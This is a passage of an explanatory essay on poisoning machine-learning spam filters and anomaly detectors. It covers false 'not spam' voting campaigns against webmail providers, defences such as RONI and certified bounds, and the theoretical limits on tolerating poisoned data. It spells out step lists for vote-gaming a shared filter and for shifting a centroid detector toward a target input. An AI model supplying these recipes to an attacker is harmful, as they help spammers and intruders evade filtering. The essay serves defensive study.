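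Graham-Cumming also recommended frequent retraining, because Lowd and Meek had found that it defeated all their attacks. But retraining can help against padded advertisements only if they enter the training set as spam. He did not consider a spammer who could choose the labels.

Two years later, *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008) drew the SpamBayes mailing list's attention to the Berkeley group's work. Mason, a co-author of the 2004 test with common English words, thought the new dictionary attack was very similar. He had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since that test, but he thought a defence might be worth implementing.

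This is useful testimony from someone who followed spam closely, but it concerns attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. Most spammers gain little from such attacks because they want their advertisements delivered. Pseudospam would also be harder to notice than a message filled with dictionary words.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reproduces four messages from real inboxes that he calls suspiciously similar to dictionary or focused attacks. None of them advertises anything. Three consist largely of rare words, which a filter would probably learn to associate with spam if it trained on the messages. The fourth has fewer rare words and repeats more of them. Nelson suggests this may be to get around a SpamAssassin rule against messages with too many different words.

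These emails don't prove that anyone was poisoning filters. A spammer may have been testing which addresses worked, or his software may have sent the padding and left out the advertisement. If the sender of the fourth message was trying to satisfy a fixed rule, he was at least partly trying to evade the filter. Nobody knows whether any filter trained on the messages or became worse as a result. Even if the messages were poison, they resemble attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail, not attacks that let spam through.

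### How a "not spam" button becomes a training label

A spammer who wants to mis-train someone's personal filter has to trick that person into mislabelling mail. Webmail providers made this unnecessary because they run one filter for millions of people and train it on the reports users send by clicking "spam" or "not spam". *Email Feedback Type* (Li and Leiba, 2011), a technical standard for passing on "not spam" reports, mentions that an email system can use them to adjust the training of an automated classifier.

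Mike Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, described one such system in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014), a post to a public mailing list. He wrote that Gmail gave each sending domain a reputation from 0 (always spam) to 100 (perfectly good), and later did the same for other features of a message, such as the sites it links to. Each reputation was a moving average of users' reports and the filter's own verdicts. The reports had much more weight so that users could correct the filter's mistakes. Most evidence that a message was legitimate came from users who did not report it as spam.

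An attack on such a filter goes like this:

1. The spammer opens or hijacks a large number of accounts with the provider.
2. He sends his advertisement to these accounts, and the filter puts it in their junk folders.
3. A hired worker or a program logs in to each account, opens the junk folder and clicks "not spam".
4. The provider records each click as evidence that the message, including its words, links and sending address, is ham.
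5. The shared filter updates its estimates and starts to treat the advertisement as legitimate.
6. The spammer sends the advertisement to everyone else, and it reaches their inboxes until enough of them report it.

The attacker here supplies both the message and the label, so he can do without the harmless text that pseudospam needs.

The spammer also benefits because few people check their junk folders. Suppose 100,000 real users receive the advertisement as junk and one in 10,000 moves it to the inbox. The provider counts ten rescued messages, or 0.01 per cent. If 1,000 accounts controlled by the spammer also receive the advertisement and rescue it, the count rises to 1,010 out of 101,000, or 1 per cent. The spammer then casts nearly all the votes on this message, and real users have little reason to report a message as spam when it is already in the junk folder.

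### Attacks on Hotmail, Gmail and a third provider

In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, a spammer from Connecticut, and several others over what it believed to be one of the largest spam attacks ever on its Hotmail service. Scarrow, Microsoft's general manager of safety services, announced the suit in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (2010). Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* reports that Microsoft also accused them of working with DeCaptcher.com, a service that solved the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups.

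MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that, according to the complaint, the accounts moved up to 200,000 of the defendants' own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen then allegedly cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that users wanted the mail, and Microsoft believed him and unblocked it. If this is right, the false reports misled Microsoft's staff as well as its filter, and some of the damage came from a human decision that no change to the learning algorithm would have prevented.

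These are Microsoft's allegations as plaintiff, but it had the account records and little reason to invent a story in which it had been fooled. An anti-spam specialist writing for Microsoft (2010) said the scheme took a lot of manual work and doubted that many spammers would go to the trouble.

False reports were also a familiar problem at Gmail. Hearn explains that a reputation system needs many users, so accounts must be free, and spammers can then sign up and mark their own mail as "not spam". Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many users. Hearn says this is "not a theoretical problem" but doesn't describe particular cases.

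Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein classes them as "model skewing", a type of data poisoning in which attackers try to move the boundary that a classifier has learned between good and bad input.

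This is first-hand evidence that spammers attack the training of one of the world's most widely used filters, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Bursztein describes attempts and does not say how many false reports each involved or whether any additional spam reached users. Google could also count only the attempts it recognised.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), which analysed four months of voting data from "a large Web mail provider". The provider was probably Yahoo Mail, since two of the paper's four authors, Anirban Dasgupta and Kilian Weinberger, had been at Yahoo Research in 2009. The researchers found that spammers were using bots (automated programs) to control large collections of hijacked accounts. The bots sent spam from these accounts and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in them. The researchers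 call this a vote gaming attack. The votes made the spam look legitimate, so the spammers' servers could keep sending for longer before the provider blocked them.

Existing methods identified hijacked accounts by the spam they sent, so they could not detect the voting. Ramachandran and colleagues used clustering to group accounts that behaved alike. A single wrong vote is weak evidence that an account is hijacked, because real users also misclick or disagree about newsletters. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when thousands of accounts repeatedly report mail from the same senders as "not spam".

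The method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. It was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods for finding accounts that send spam. The hijackings were not confirmed, but even if many of the accounts had not been compromised, this was clearly more than an occasional experiment by a few spammers. Bots had also removed the obstacle that made the Hotmail scheme look laborious a year earlier.

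Mason's observation in 2008 is compatible with the later evidence from providers, because Mason had looked for strange messages sent to mis-train filters. A spammer can instead send ordinary spam to his own accounts and report it as "not spam", and only the provider can see those reports.

### Personal and shared filters

In the Berkeley experiment, it took only about a hundred pseudospam messages to mis-train one person's filter. To mis-train 200,000 such filters, each belonging to a different person, a spammer would have to plant about 20 million messages and fool every owner separately.

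A thousand false votes might do the same against a shared filter. Suppose the filter delivers an advertisement as long as "not spam" votes outnumber "spam" votes, and one in 200 real recipients reports it as spam. A thousand false "not spam" votes would then keep it in the inbox until about 200,000 people had received it. Real filters use much more than a count of votes, so the spammer may need far more false votes, but he pays for them only once and they affect filtering for every user.

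The votes are cheap because webmail accounts are cheap. Hearn reported that a Russian shop sold Hotmail accounts for $10 per thousand and Gmail accounts for about ten times as much, up from about $25 when his team began to build defences against bulk sign-ups. He doubted that the Gmail price could go much higher, since a seller can pass phone verification by buying SIM cards in bulk. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes outages at a Microsoft customer in March 2023, caused by a flood of fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail accounts that Microsoft traced to a group based in Vietnam. Those accounts were used to abuse free trials, but a spammer could use the same kind of account to vote.

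One advantage of a shared filter is that the first people to report the advertisement protect everyone who would have received it later, while the owner of a personal filter has to correct it alone. How much this helps depends on how quickly the filter processes reports. The first version of Gmail's reputation system processed them in batches, which took hours, and spammers tried to finish sending before it caught up. Google replaced it with a system that recalculated reputations continuously, and Hearn thought that even three minutes would be too slow.

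### What a provider can check

SpamBayes learns only from the messages and the labels its owner gives them. A webmail provider also knows which account cast each "spam" or "not spam" vote, when and how that account was opened, and what else it has done. The provider can use this information to decide how much to count each vote.

Bursztein recommends ensuring that no small group of users or IP addresses supplies a large share of the training data. A provider can limit the number of examples it accepts from each user, or give each successive report from a user less weight. If an account's second report counts half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so on, 200 reports from one account count about as much as single reports from six accounts.

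This limits a spammer with a few accounts but does little against one with millions. The Hotmail defendants allegedly moved up to 200,000 messages a day. If they spread these over two million accounts, each account needed only one "not spam" click every ten days, which is fewer than many real users make.

A provider can also weight reports by the reputation of the account, which might be higher if the account is old, has received and answered ordinary mail, and has usually agreed with other users in its earlier reports. If a report from a new account counts for a twentieth as much as one from a trusted account, a thousand new accounts have the influence of fifty trusted ones. This does very little harm to honest newcomers, because the filter can learn from everybody else's reports in the meantime.

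A patient spammer can earn trust by casting honest votes from his accounts for a few months. This at least makes the attack more expensive and riskier, since it ties up accounts he has paid for and exposes them to detection. Hijacking accounts is an easier way to get that trust, because they come with their real owners' history. Reputation and age checks therefore protect much less against the bots that Ramachandran and colleagues found than against newly opened accounts.

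Coordination is harder to hide, because the accounts have to vote for the same campaign before it ends. A spammer could spread their votes across unrelated messages to look less uniform, but the votes for other people's mail would not help his own.

Detection of coordinated voting will sometimes be wrong. If the 0.17 per cent false positive rate is the share of honest accounts that the method flags, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Closing those accounts would be a serious mistake, and closing hijacked accounts would hurt owners who are themselves victims. Ignoring votes from flagged accounts does almost no harm, and most of the owners would never notice.

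Bursztein also advises providers to test a retrained classifier before putting it into use. They can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on its verdicts, and see how much the two sets of verdicts differ. They can also require it to classify a curated set of attacks and normal messages correctly. These checks should catch a broad loss of accuracy. They are less likely to catch an attack that makes the filter accept one new campaign, because the curated set contains only older spam and the verdicts on most other mail stay the same.

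### Combining the two kinds of filter

A provider could avoid the problem by giving each user a separate filter, but most people report too little mail to train one. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) proposed a compromise between separate filters and a single shared one. Four of the five authors worked at Yahoo Research, and they gave malicious voting by spammers as one reason a shared filter is hard to build.

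Their filter gives every word a shared weight and a personal weight for each user, and classifies a message by the sum of both. If one user likes a newsletter that others report as spam, the filter can store this preference in that user's personal weights without changing the shared ones. To save memory, the filter keeps all these weights in a fixed number of slots. It assigns them with a hash function, a formula that turns any string of letters into a slot number, and some weights end up in the same slot.

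The researchers tried this on 3.2 million emails from 400,000 users, training on ten days of mail and testing on the next four. With about four million slots, the combined filter left 30 per cent less spam in inboxes than the baseline shared filter, while wrongly blocking ham at the same rate. With enough slots, even users who had reported nothing benefited. The researchers attribute this to the personal weights absorbing unusual opinions, and possibly malicious labels, so that the shared weights reflect what most users agree on.

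They then simulated malicious users on a public collection of 75,419 emails by randomly labelling the mail of 20 or 40 per cent of the recipients. Both filters got worse, but with enough slots the combined filter clearly did better than the shared one. Attenberg and colleagues argue that random labels are a harder test than consistently false ones, because the filter could learn to reverse the labels of a user who always lies.

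This argument covers a liar's own mail, but not other people's mail when many accounts lie together about a new campaign. Suppose the advertisement contains a web address that nobody has reported before. Each "not spam" vote moves the shared weight of that address and the voter's personal weight for it by the same amount. If 1,000 accounts vote once each, the shared weight changes 1,000 times and each personal weight changes once, so the shared weight ends up 1,000 times as large as the average personal one. Real users have not yet voted on the address, so nothing pushes the shared weight back. Random labels do not reproduce this situation, because they are as likely to mark the spammer's message "spam" as "not spam".

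## Testing each message before the filter learns from it

Someone who runs SpamBayes on his own mail lacks the account records that a webmail provider can check. The Berkeley group proposed a defence for this situation called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a message, RONI trains small test filters with and without it, and excludes the message from training if the filters trained with it perform noticeably worse. Udam Saini, a member of the group, studied an early version in a 2008 master's thesis.

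The group designed RONI to stop attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. It works very well against the broadest of these attacks, but much less well against those aimed at a single message, the kind a spammer with one advertisement to deliver would use.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

The group tested RONI on two availability attacks. In both, the victim trains the filter on the attacker's messages as spam, and the filter learns to treat the ordinary words in them as evidence of spam.

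In a dictionary attack, every message contains a huge list of words. One version used the 98,568 words of Aspell, a free spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. Barreno and colleagues added about ten such messages to inboxes of about 1,000 emails, making the attack messages 1 per cent of the training set. SpamBayes then classified only 66 per cent of legitimate mail as ham after the Aspell attack and 47 per cent after the Usenet attack. In an idealised version, where each message contained every possible token, the share fell to 4.6 per cent. A user whose filter works this badly has to search the spam folder for legitimate mail or switch the filter off, and will see the advertisements in both cases.

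Training only on messages of normal length would be a simple defence, but it would only force an attacker to send more messages. Nelson points out that the attacker can split the dictionary over many shorter ones. A limit of 5,000 tokens would exclude fewer than 1 per cent of the legitimate messages in the email collection that the group used.

The focused attack is meant to block one message that the victim is about to receive. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. The company sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. In Nelson's later tests, the attacker knew half the words in the expected message and planted 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000. SpamBayes then classified the expected message as spam or unsure more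 than 90 per cent of the time.

### How RONI tests a message

RONI needs an initial set of messages with labels that the user trusts. In the fuller version, which the group tested in 2010, this set had about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages at random for calibration.
2. From the remaining messages, draw a training set of 100 and a separate quiz set of 100. Do this three times.
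3. Train a filter on each training set and count how many ham and how many spam messages in the matching quiz set it classifies correctly.
4. Add the candidate message, with its label, to each training set. Train again and repeat the count.
5. Average the change over the three pairs, separately for ham and for spam.
6. Measure the effect of each calibration message in the same way, and calculate the median and standard deviation of these effects.
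7. Reject the candidate if its effect on either ham or spam is more than three standard deviations below the median.

Suppose the calibration messages have a median effect of zero on the number of correctly classified ham messages, with a standard deviation of 1.2. RONI then rejects any candidate that lowers that number by more than 3.6, averaged across the test filters. The calibration is necessary because even a harmless message changes a few classifications when the training set is this small.

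The small training sets also make the effect of a single message visible. A word that occurs in 2 per cent of legitimate mail and in no spam appears about once in a training set with 50 ham messages, which gives it a token score of 0.25. If the filter then trains on one dictionary message as spam, the score rises to about 0.50, and SpamBayes stops using the word as evidence. In an inbox with 5,000 ham messages, the word would have occurred about 100 times, and the same dictionary message would raise its score only from 0.005 to 0.015. RONI thus shows the harm that many such messages would do in the full inbox.

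### What RONI caught

In the first test, in 2008, Nelson and colleagues used even smaller sets of 20 training messages and 50 quiz messages, drawn five times. Training on any one dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced that number by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two figures would therefore have caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

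The 2010 test confirmed the result for dictionary attacks. RONI rejected every message from all three versions of the attack, and each had an effect more than five standard deviations from the median. With those messages removed, SpamBayes again recognised 95 per cent of ham. But every dictionary message in these tests contained the whole word list. RONI measures the harm each message does, so an attacker might get past it by splitting the list across several messages that each do less harm.

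When Barreno and colleagues tried RONI on 1,000 ordinary messages, it also rejected 2.8 per cent of the ham and 3.1 per cent of the spam. If the effects of ordinary messages followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations on each of two measures would exclude at most about 0.3 per cent of them. Evidently a fair number of ordinary messages have unusually bad effects on a small filter.

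Training without these messages did not make SpamBayes worse overall. The share of ham it recognised fell from 97 to 95 per cent, mostly because it marked more ham as unsure, while the share of spam it caught rose from 80 to 87 per cent. Barreno and colleagues suggest that training on some ordinary emails makes the filter less accurate.

The test made training about a hundred times slower, because the researchers trained complete filters several times for every candidate. They describe their program as unoptimised, and much of this work is probably avoidable. SpamBayes only counts tokens, so a program could add a candidate's tokens to an existing filter and remove them after the quiz. But it would still have to classify 300 quiz messages for each candidate.

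The group also tried a defence that needs less computation. It leaves the training data alone and adjusts the thresholds between ham, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of nearly all mail, so spam may still score higher than ham, and new thresholds might separate them. The group trained the filter on half of the training set and used the other half to choose the thresholds. The filter then classified no ham as spam, but it classified almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the inbox. Pseudospam would also defeat this method, because it lowers the scores of one spammer's mail and leaves most other scores where they were, so no threshold can separate his advertisements from ham without misjudging other mail.

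### Why an attack on one message gets through

RONI removed only 7 per cent of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10 per cent of the target's words, and 25 per cent when he had guessed all of them. The table shows how the filter then classified the messages the attacker wanted to block, with attack messages making up 1 per cent of the training set.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Recognised as ham without RONI | Recognised as ham with RONI | Classified as spam without RONI | Classified as spam with RONI |
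|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

Even at the level where it did best, RONI rescued about one target in five and removed 25 per cent of attack messages. The closeness of these shares suggests that it tended to detect either most of the messages in an attack or hardly any, which would make sense because all messages aimed at one target contain similar words.

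Barreno and colleagues attribute the weakness to what the quiz sets contain. A dictionary message damages the filter's judgement of almost any legitimate email, so the damage appears in any random sample. A focused message mainly affects one email that has not arrived yet and so cannot be in the quiz, which means the filter can misjudge that email while doing as well as before on old mail. If the attacker guesses more of the email's words, his messages also overlap more with other legitimate mail, which is probably why RONI then catches more of them.

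An attacker who wants a future spam message delivered has the same advantage. In the watch advertisement example, the planted advice makes nine common words look more like ham. This changes the quiz results only if the filter relied on those words to recognise old spam in the quiz. RONI would be more likely to detect a harmless message containing "Viagra", because many old spam messages contain that word and some might now pass. But those old messages already make it hard to mis-train the filter on "Viagra". RONI therefore adds the least protection against spam with innocuous or previously rare features, which is where the filter needs it most.

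Pseudospam should be particularly hard for RONI to detect. Suppose only five of 10,000 old messages contain the header tokens that a spammer wants the filter to trust. A random quiz set of 100 then has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them, and if it does, it usually includes just one. Even if the planted message changes the filter's verdict on that one, a single error is well within the normal variation seen in the first RONI test. The attack also hardly affects mail from other senders, so a test for damage to ordinary mail would be unlikely to reject the planted message.

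The group does not appear to have tested RONI against pseudospam. Nelson's dissertation covers both in the same chapter, but it reports RONI results only for ordinary mail, dictionary attacks and focused attacks. The claim that RONI would miss most pseudospam is therefore an inference from how RONI works and from its poor results against focused attacks.

One could try to repair the test by putting a candidate's headers on old spam and adding the resulting messages to the quiz. RONI would then reject the candidate if training on it made the filter accept those messages. However, a new customer's first email would often fail this test too, because training on it as ham also teaches the filter to trust new headers. The filter has to learn to trust an honest stranger's headers in the same way that a pseudospammer wants it to trust his, and it can't tell from a single message which of them sent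 it.

### New kinds of spam

Barreno and colleagues concede that RONI may slow down learning. A new type of spam that a user labels correctly may differ greatly from earlier spam and resemble some legitimate mail. Training on it could make the filter do worse on the quiz, and RONI would then reject a useful example. They say this effect is hard to quantify and may or may not matter in practice.

The fraudulent refund notices mentioned earlier are a likely case. If a user reports the first one as spam, training on it raises the spam scores of words such as "refund" and "tax", so the small test filters may no longer classify the genuine notices in the quiz as legitimate. The full filter might make fewer of these errors, because it has trained on many more genuine notices and one new example would change its scores much less. But RONI would exclude the report before the full filter could learn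 from it, and the fraudulent notices would keep arriving.

This is a serious drawback for a filter that retrains to keep up with changing spam. RONI's quiz consists of old mail, so it favours messages consistent with that mail. A spammer might also exploit this by filling an advertisement with common business words, so that RONI rejects correct reports of it as harmful. He would not have to plant anything in the training set, because the defence would keep the filter from learning from those reports.

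Adding recent mail to the quiz would reduce the problem, but the quiz needs trustworthy labels, and an attacker has had less time to influence the labels of old mail. A poisoned message that passes the test once can also weaken later tests. If the operator adds accepted messages to the trusted set, some will be used for the quiz or calibration in later weeks. A pseudospam message labeled "ham" would then count as an error if the filter correctly treated its headers as evidence of spam.

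### How much poison any learner can tolerate

Another method might catch more than RONI does, but there is a limit to what any method can guarantee. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that, for a permitted error rate ε, no learner can guarantee to keep both missed spam and blocked ham below ε once an attacker controls ε/(1 + ε) of the training data, the threshold given earlier. This holds however much data and computing time the learner has. If ε is 5 per cent, the threshold is about 4.8 per cent of the training data.

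The proof constructs two situations that require different verdicts but produce the same training data. Only four messages exist in each: A, B, C and D. A is always spam and B is always ham, and each makes up 95 per cent of its class. In the first situation, C is the remaining 5 per cent of spam and D is the remaining 5 per cent of ham. In the second, C and D are swapped.

The attacker replaces 4.76 per cent of the examples in each class. In the first situation he inserts D among the spam and C among the ham. Out of 10,000 examples labelled "spam", 9,048 are then A, 476 are C and 476 are D. Out of 10,000 labelled "ham", 9,048 are B, 476 are C and 476 are D. In the second situation he inserts C among the spam and D among the ham, and the numbers are the same.

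The learner cannot distinguish the two situations, and collecting more messages does not help because the proportions stay the same. If it classifies C as spam and D as ham, it is correct in the first situation. In the second, it misses 5 per cent of spam and blocks 5 per cent of ham, so neither error rate is below 5 per cent. Any other choice fails in at least one of the two situations.

Deliberate errors are much harder to deal with than random ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, provided the share of wrong labels stays clearly below half, but that no learner can get its error rate much below the share of errors in the training data when an adversary chooses them.

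Learning also becomes more expensive as the attacker's share approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the learner needs a number of examples on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where Δ is the distance between the attacker's share and the limit, and d measures how varied the candidate rules are. Halving the distance quadruples the first term and doubles the second. A filter with limited training data may therefore fail well before the attacker reaches 4.8 per cent.

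The bound limits overall error, so it does little to stop a spammer with one campaign. If his advertisements make up 1 per cent of all spam, the attack can succeed completely, with every copy delivered, and the filter can still meet the guarantee by missing less than 5 per cent of spam overall.

Staying below the limit therefore does not protect against an integrity attack. Kearns and Li also show that a learner can achieve error rates below ε if the attacker controls less than ε/4 of the examples, or 1.25 per cent in this case. The learner has to find a rule that disagrees with as few training examples as possible, which may take an impractical amount of computing. In the pseudospam experiment the attacker controlled only 1 per cent, and SpamBayes classified more than 80 per cent of the attacker's spam as ham or unsure. SpamBayes does not use that kind of learner, but even a filter that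 did could let a small spam campaign through and keep its overall error low.

Barreno and colleagues recommend exploring a different kind of guarantee, which comes from running several filters at once. A combined filter weights each one's classification by its past performance. For some versions of this method, mathematicians have proved that the combined filter's average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single filter, even if an attacker controls all the data. This helps if at least one filter resists the attack, but is of little use if all of them have learned to treat the same pseudospam headers as signs of legitimate mail. This guarantee also concerns average loss, so one small campaign could succeed without affecting it much.

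### Certified defences

The general limit does not determine how much damage an attacker could do to a particular filter that uses a particular cleaning method. Testing the filter against known attacks cannot determine this either, because somebody may invent a better attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated approximate upper bounds on the damage that any attack of a certain kind could do.

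They consider a defender who first discards outliers, meaning examples that look too different from others with the same label, and then trains a linear classifier. A linear classifier gives each feature, such as a word, a weight and adds up the weights. If θ stands for the weights and the attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a share β of the n clean ones, the bound is the smallest value, over all θ, of

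(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) + β · max ℓ(θ; x, y)

The sum is over the clean examples, and the maximum is over all examples that would pass the cleaning, including ones nobody has written yet.

The formula holds because training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so that total is no higher than for any other fixed weights θ. For a fixed θ, each poisoned example adds at most the maximum loss. Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 1 on any example that passes the cleaning. With 3 per cent poison, the average loss on clean data after training is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.08.

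The bound holds only if there is enough training data to represent future data and if the cleaning removes little that is important from the clean data. Calculating it also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage.

The results varied greatly between datasets. For a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, the researchers certified an error of at most 7 per cent even with 30 per cent poison, provided that the defender knew the true average of each class and could discard examples far from it. A real defender has to estimate those averages from data that include the poison, so the attacker could shift them, get more extreme examples accepted and raise the error to 40 per cent. Any filter that chooses what to learn next by comparing it with what it has already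 accepted is open to the same attack.

Text was harder to protect. On a collection of film reviews, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, even though the defender knew the true averages. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives an attacker many ways to write a harmful example that passes as normal. On the spam collection they tested, based on the Enron archive, the certified bound was far from the damage done by the best attack they found, so it gives little indication of how safe that filter was.

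These certificates all concern the average loss on ordinary data. Steinhardt and colleagues study what they call indiscriminate availability attacks and do not address attacks on individual messages.

### Attacks that pass data cleaning

A year later, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same researchers (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attacked a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 Enron messages. With 3 per cent poison, or about 124 messages, they raised its error rate from 3 to 24 per cent. They tested five cleaning methods, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of the examples in each class, and none stopped the attack.

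One of the methods measures how far each message is from its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training set. This catches isolated messages, but an attacker can evade it by sending several similar ones, so that each has near neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the classifiers they studied and under fairly general conditions, two distinct examples, one for each label, can have the same effect as any larger variety if the attacker repeats them often enough. Discarding exact duplicates would not help much, because he can vary the copies slightly.

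Other methods measure a message's distance from the average of each class, which a few clustered messages can hardly move. The attack on these methods searches for the most damaging examples within the permitted distance. It alternates between training the classifier on the current poison and adjusting the poison to increase the classifier's error. It moves any example that exceeds the limit back inside. One version of the attack raised the error on the Enron data to 13 per cent with only 1 per cent poison.

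The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the cleaning methods and even the test messages. He also chooses the labels of his poison. Its words need not form sentences, so a person reading it might easily notice something wrong. Earlier attacks that ignored the defences failed against them, which suggests that ordinary cleaning still stops attackers who do not plan for it.

RONI was not among the five methods. It might do better against this attack because it measures a message's effect on accuracy, not how unusual the message is. One poisoned message in a RONI training set of 100 is 1 per cent of the data, which was enough to cause a large rise in error in the Enron test. Both approaches look less promising against pseudospam. One of the five methods discards examples that the classifier fits badly, but the pseudospam message in the earlier calculation scored 0.01 with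 a ham label, an almost perfect fit.

The experiments by Koh and colleagues measure average error on ordinary mail, so they are not integrity attacks either. But most of their methods also work if the attacker chooses a different set of test examples. They give the example of an attacker who wants a fake news detector to accept everything from a certain website. A spammer could likewise use his planned advertisements as the test set and search for training messages that pass the cleaning and make the filter accept those advertisements.

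## Detectors that retrain on the inputs they accept

RONI needs messages whose labels the user trusts. A detector can also screen its own training data, by retraining on an input only if it has just classified that input as normal. Barreno and colleagues analysed this form of self-training in their 2006 paper and called it bootstrapping.

An attacker can gradually shift the limit of what such a detector accepts by sending inputs that fall just inside it. Training on these moves the limit, so his next inputs can lie a little further out. He cannot teach the detector to accept a harmful input by sending it over and over, because the detector rejects it every time and does not train on it.

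*Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the problem first came up in the design of virus and intrusion detectors that look for abnormal emails or network packets. These anomaly detectors learn what normal data look like and flag whatever differs too much. They are useful when examples of attacks are scarce or the next attack may be of a new kind.

### A sphere that moves

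The detector in the 2006 model treats each input as a point in space, with one coordinate for each feature. It calculates the mean of its training points and draws a sphere of fixed radius R around it. Points inside the sphere are normal, and points outside are anomalies. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular point G outside the sphere, such as a network packet that carries an intrusion. In the terms of the taxonomy, this is a targeted causative integrity attack, and it goes like this:

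1. The attacker sends points that lie on the straight line from the centre to G, just inside the surface of the sphere.
2. The detector classifies them as normal and adds them to its training set.
3. It recalculates the mean, which is now closer to G, and moves the sphere there.
4. The attacker sends new points just inside the new surface, and continues until the sphere contains G.

A point on the surface of the region the detector accepts moves the mean further than any point inside it. If the point is off the line from the mean to the attacker's target, some of that movement is in a direction the attacker doesn't need.

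If G is four radii from the centre, the centre has to move three radii for the sphere to reach it. Let D be the distance the centre moves, in radii, and M(i) the number of points the attacker has planted by the end of round i. Suppose for now that the training set contains only these points.

Every point he adds in round i lies one radius ahead of the current centre. The mean therefore moves forward by the share of the training set that is new:

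(M(i) − M(i−1)) / M(i) = 1 − M(i−1)/M(i)

In the first round there are no earlier points, so the centre moves one full radius however many points he sends. Adding up T rounds gives

D = T − Σ M(i−1)/M(i)

with the sum running from i = 2 to T. Ten points in a single round move the centre 1 radius. One point in each of ten rounds moves it 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93 radii. Spreading the points out works better because the detector retrains in between, and each retraining lets the attacker place his next point further out.

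If he has time for only T rounds, he has to send some points in batches. Large early batches are a mistake, because those points stay in the training set and hold the centre back later. The best schedule for M points in total is

M(i) = M^((i−1)/(T−1))

so the total grows by the same factor in every round. With 100 points and three rounds, the totals are 1, 10 and 100, which means batches of 1, 9 and 90. This moves the centre 2.8 radii. Substituting the schedule into the formula for D and solving for M gives the smallest number of points that can move the centre by D:

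M ≥ ((T−1)/(T−D))^(T−1)

The attacker needs at least 27 points to move the detector three radii in four rounds. With more rounds, the bound falls towards e^(D−1), where D is the distance in radii, which is about 7.4 points here. He cannot send fractions of a point, so in practice he needs eleven, one per round.

These numbers are so small because the detector started with no clean data. If it has already trained on N clean points, the same batch makes up a smaller share of the training set, and each round moves the centre by

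1 − (N + M(i−1))/(N + M(i))

For any x between 0 and 1, 1 − x is at most −ln x. The sum over all rounds is therefore at most ln(1 + M/N), and so

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With N = 1,000, the attacker needs about 649 points to move the centre half a radius, 1,718 to move it one radius and 19,086 to move it three radii. The number grows exponentially because each new point moves the centre less as his earlier points enlarge the training set.

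A smaller sphere also makes the attack harder. Suppose G is four units from the centre. If the radius is two units, the centre must move one radius, which takes 1,718 points, but if the radius is one unit, it must move three radii, which takes 19,086. However, a smaller sphere also excludes more legitimate inputs.

This model's assumptions favour the attacker even more than those of the causative game. He knows exactly where the centre is and can produce an input anywhere. Most importantly, no new clean data arrive after the first N points, so everything the detector learns during the attack comes from him. Barreno and colleagues suggested extending the model by adding clean data in every round. But the model also favours the defender by unrealistically assuming that the detector never discards old data.

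### What changes when the detector forgets

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, call the exponential result optimistic and not very useful in practice, because a detector that keeps everything adapts to changes in normal data more and more slowly. They therefore studied the same kind of detector with a training set of fixed size n. Whenever it accepts a new point, it discards an old one, according to one of four rules:

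- discard the oldest point;
- discard a random point;
- discard the point nearest to the new one;
- remove one point's worth of the current average, which requires storing only the average itself.

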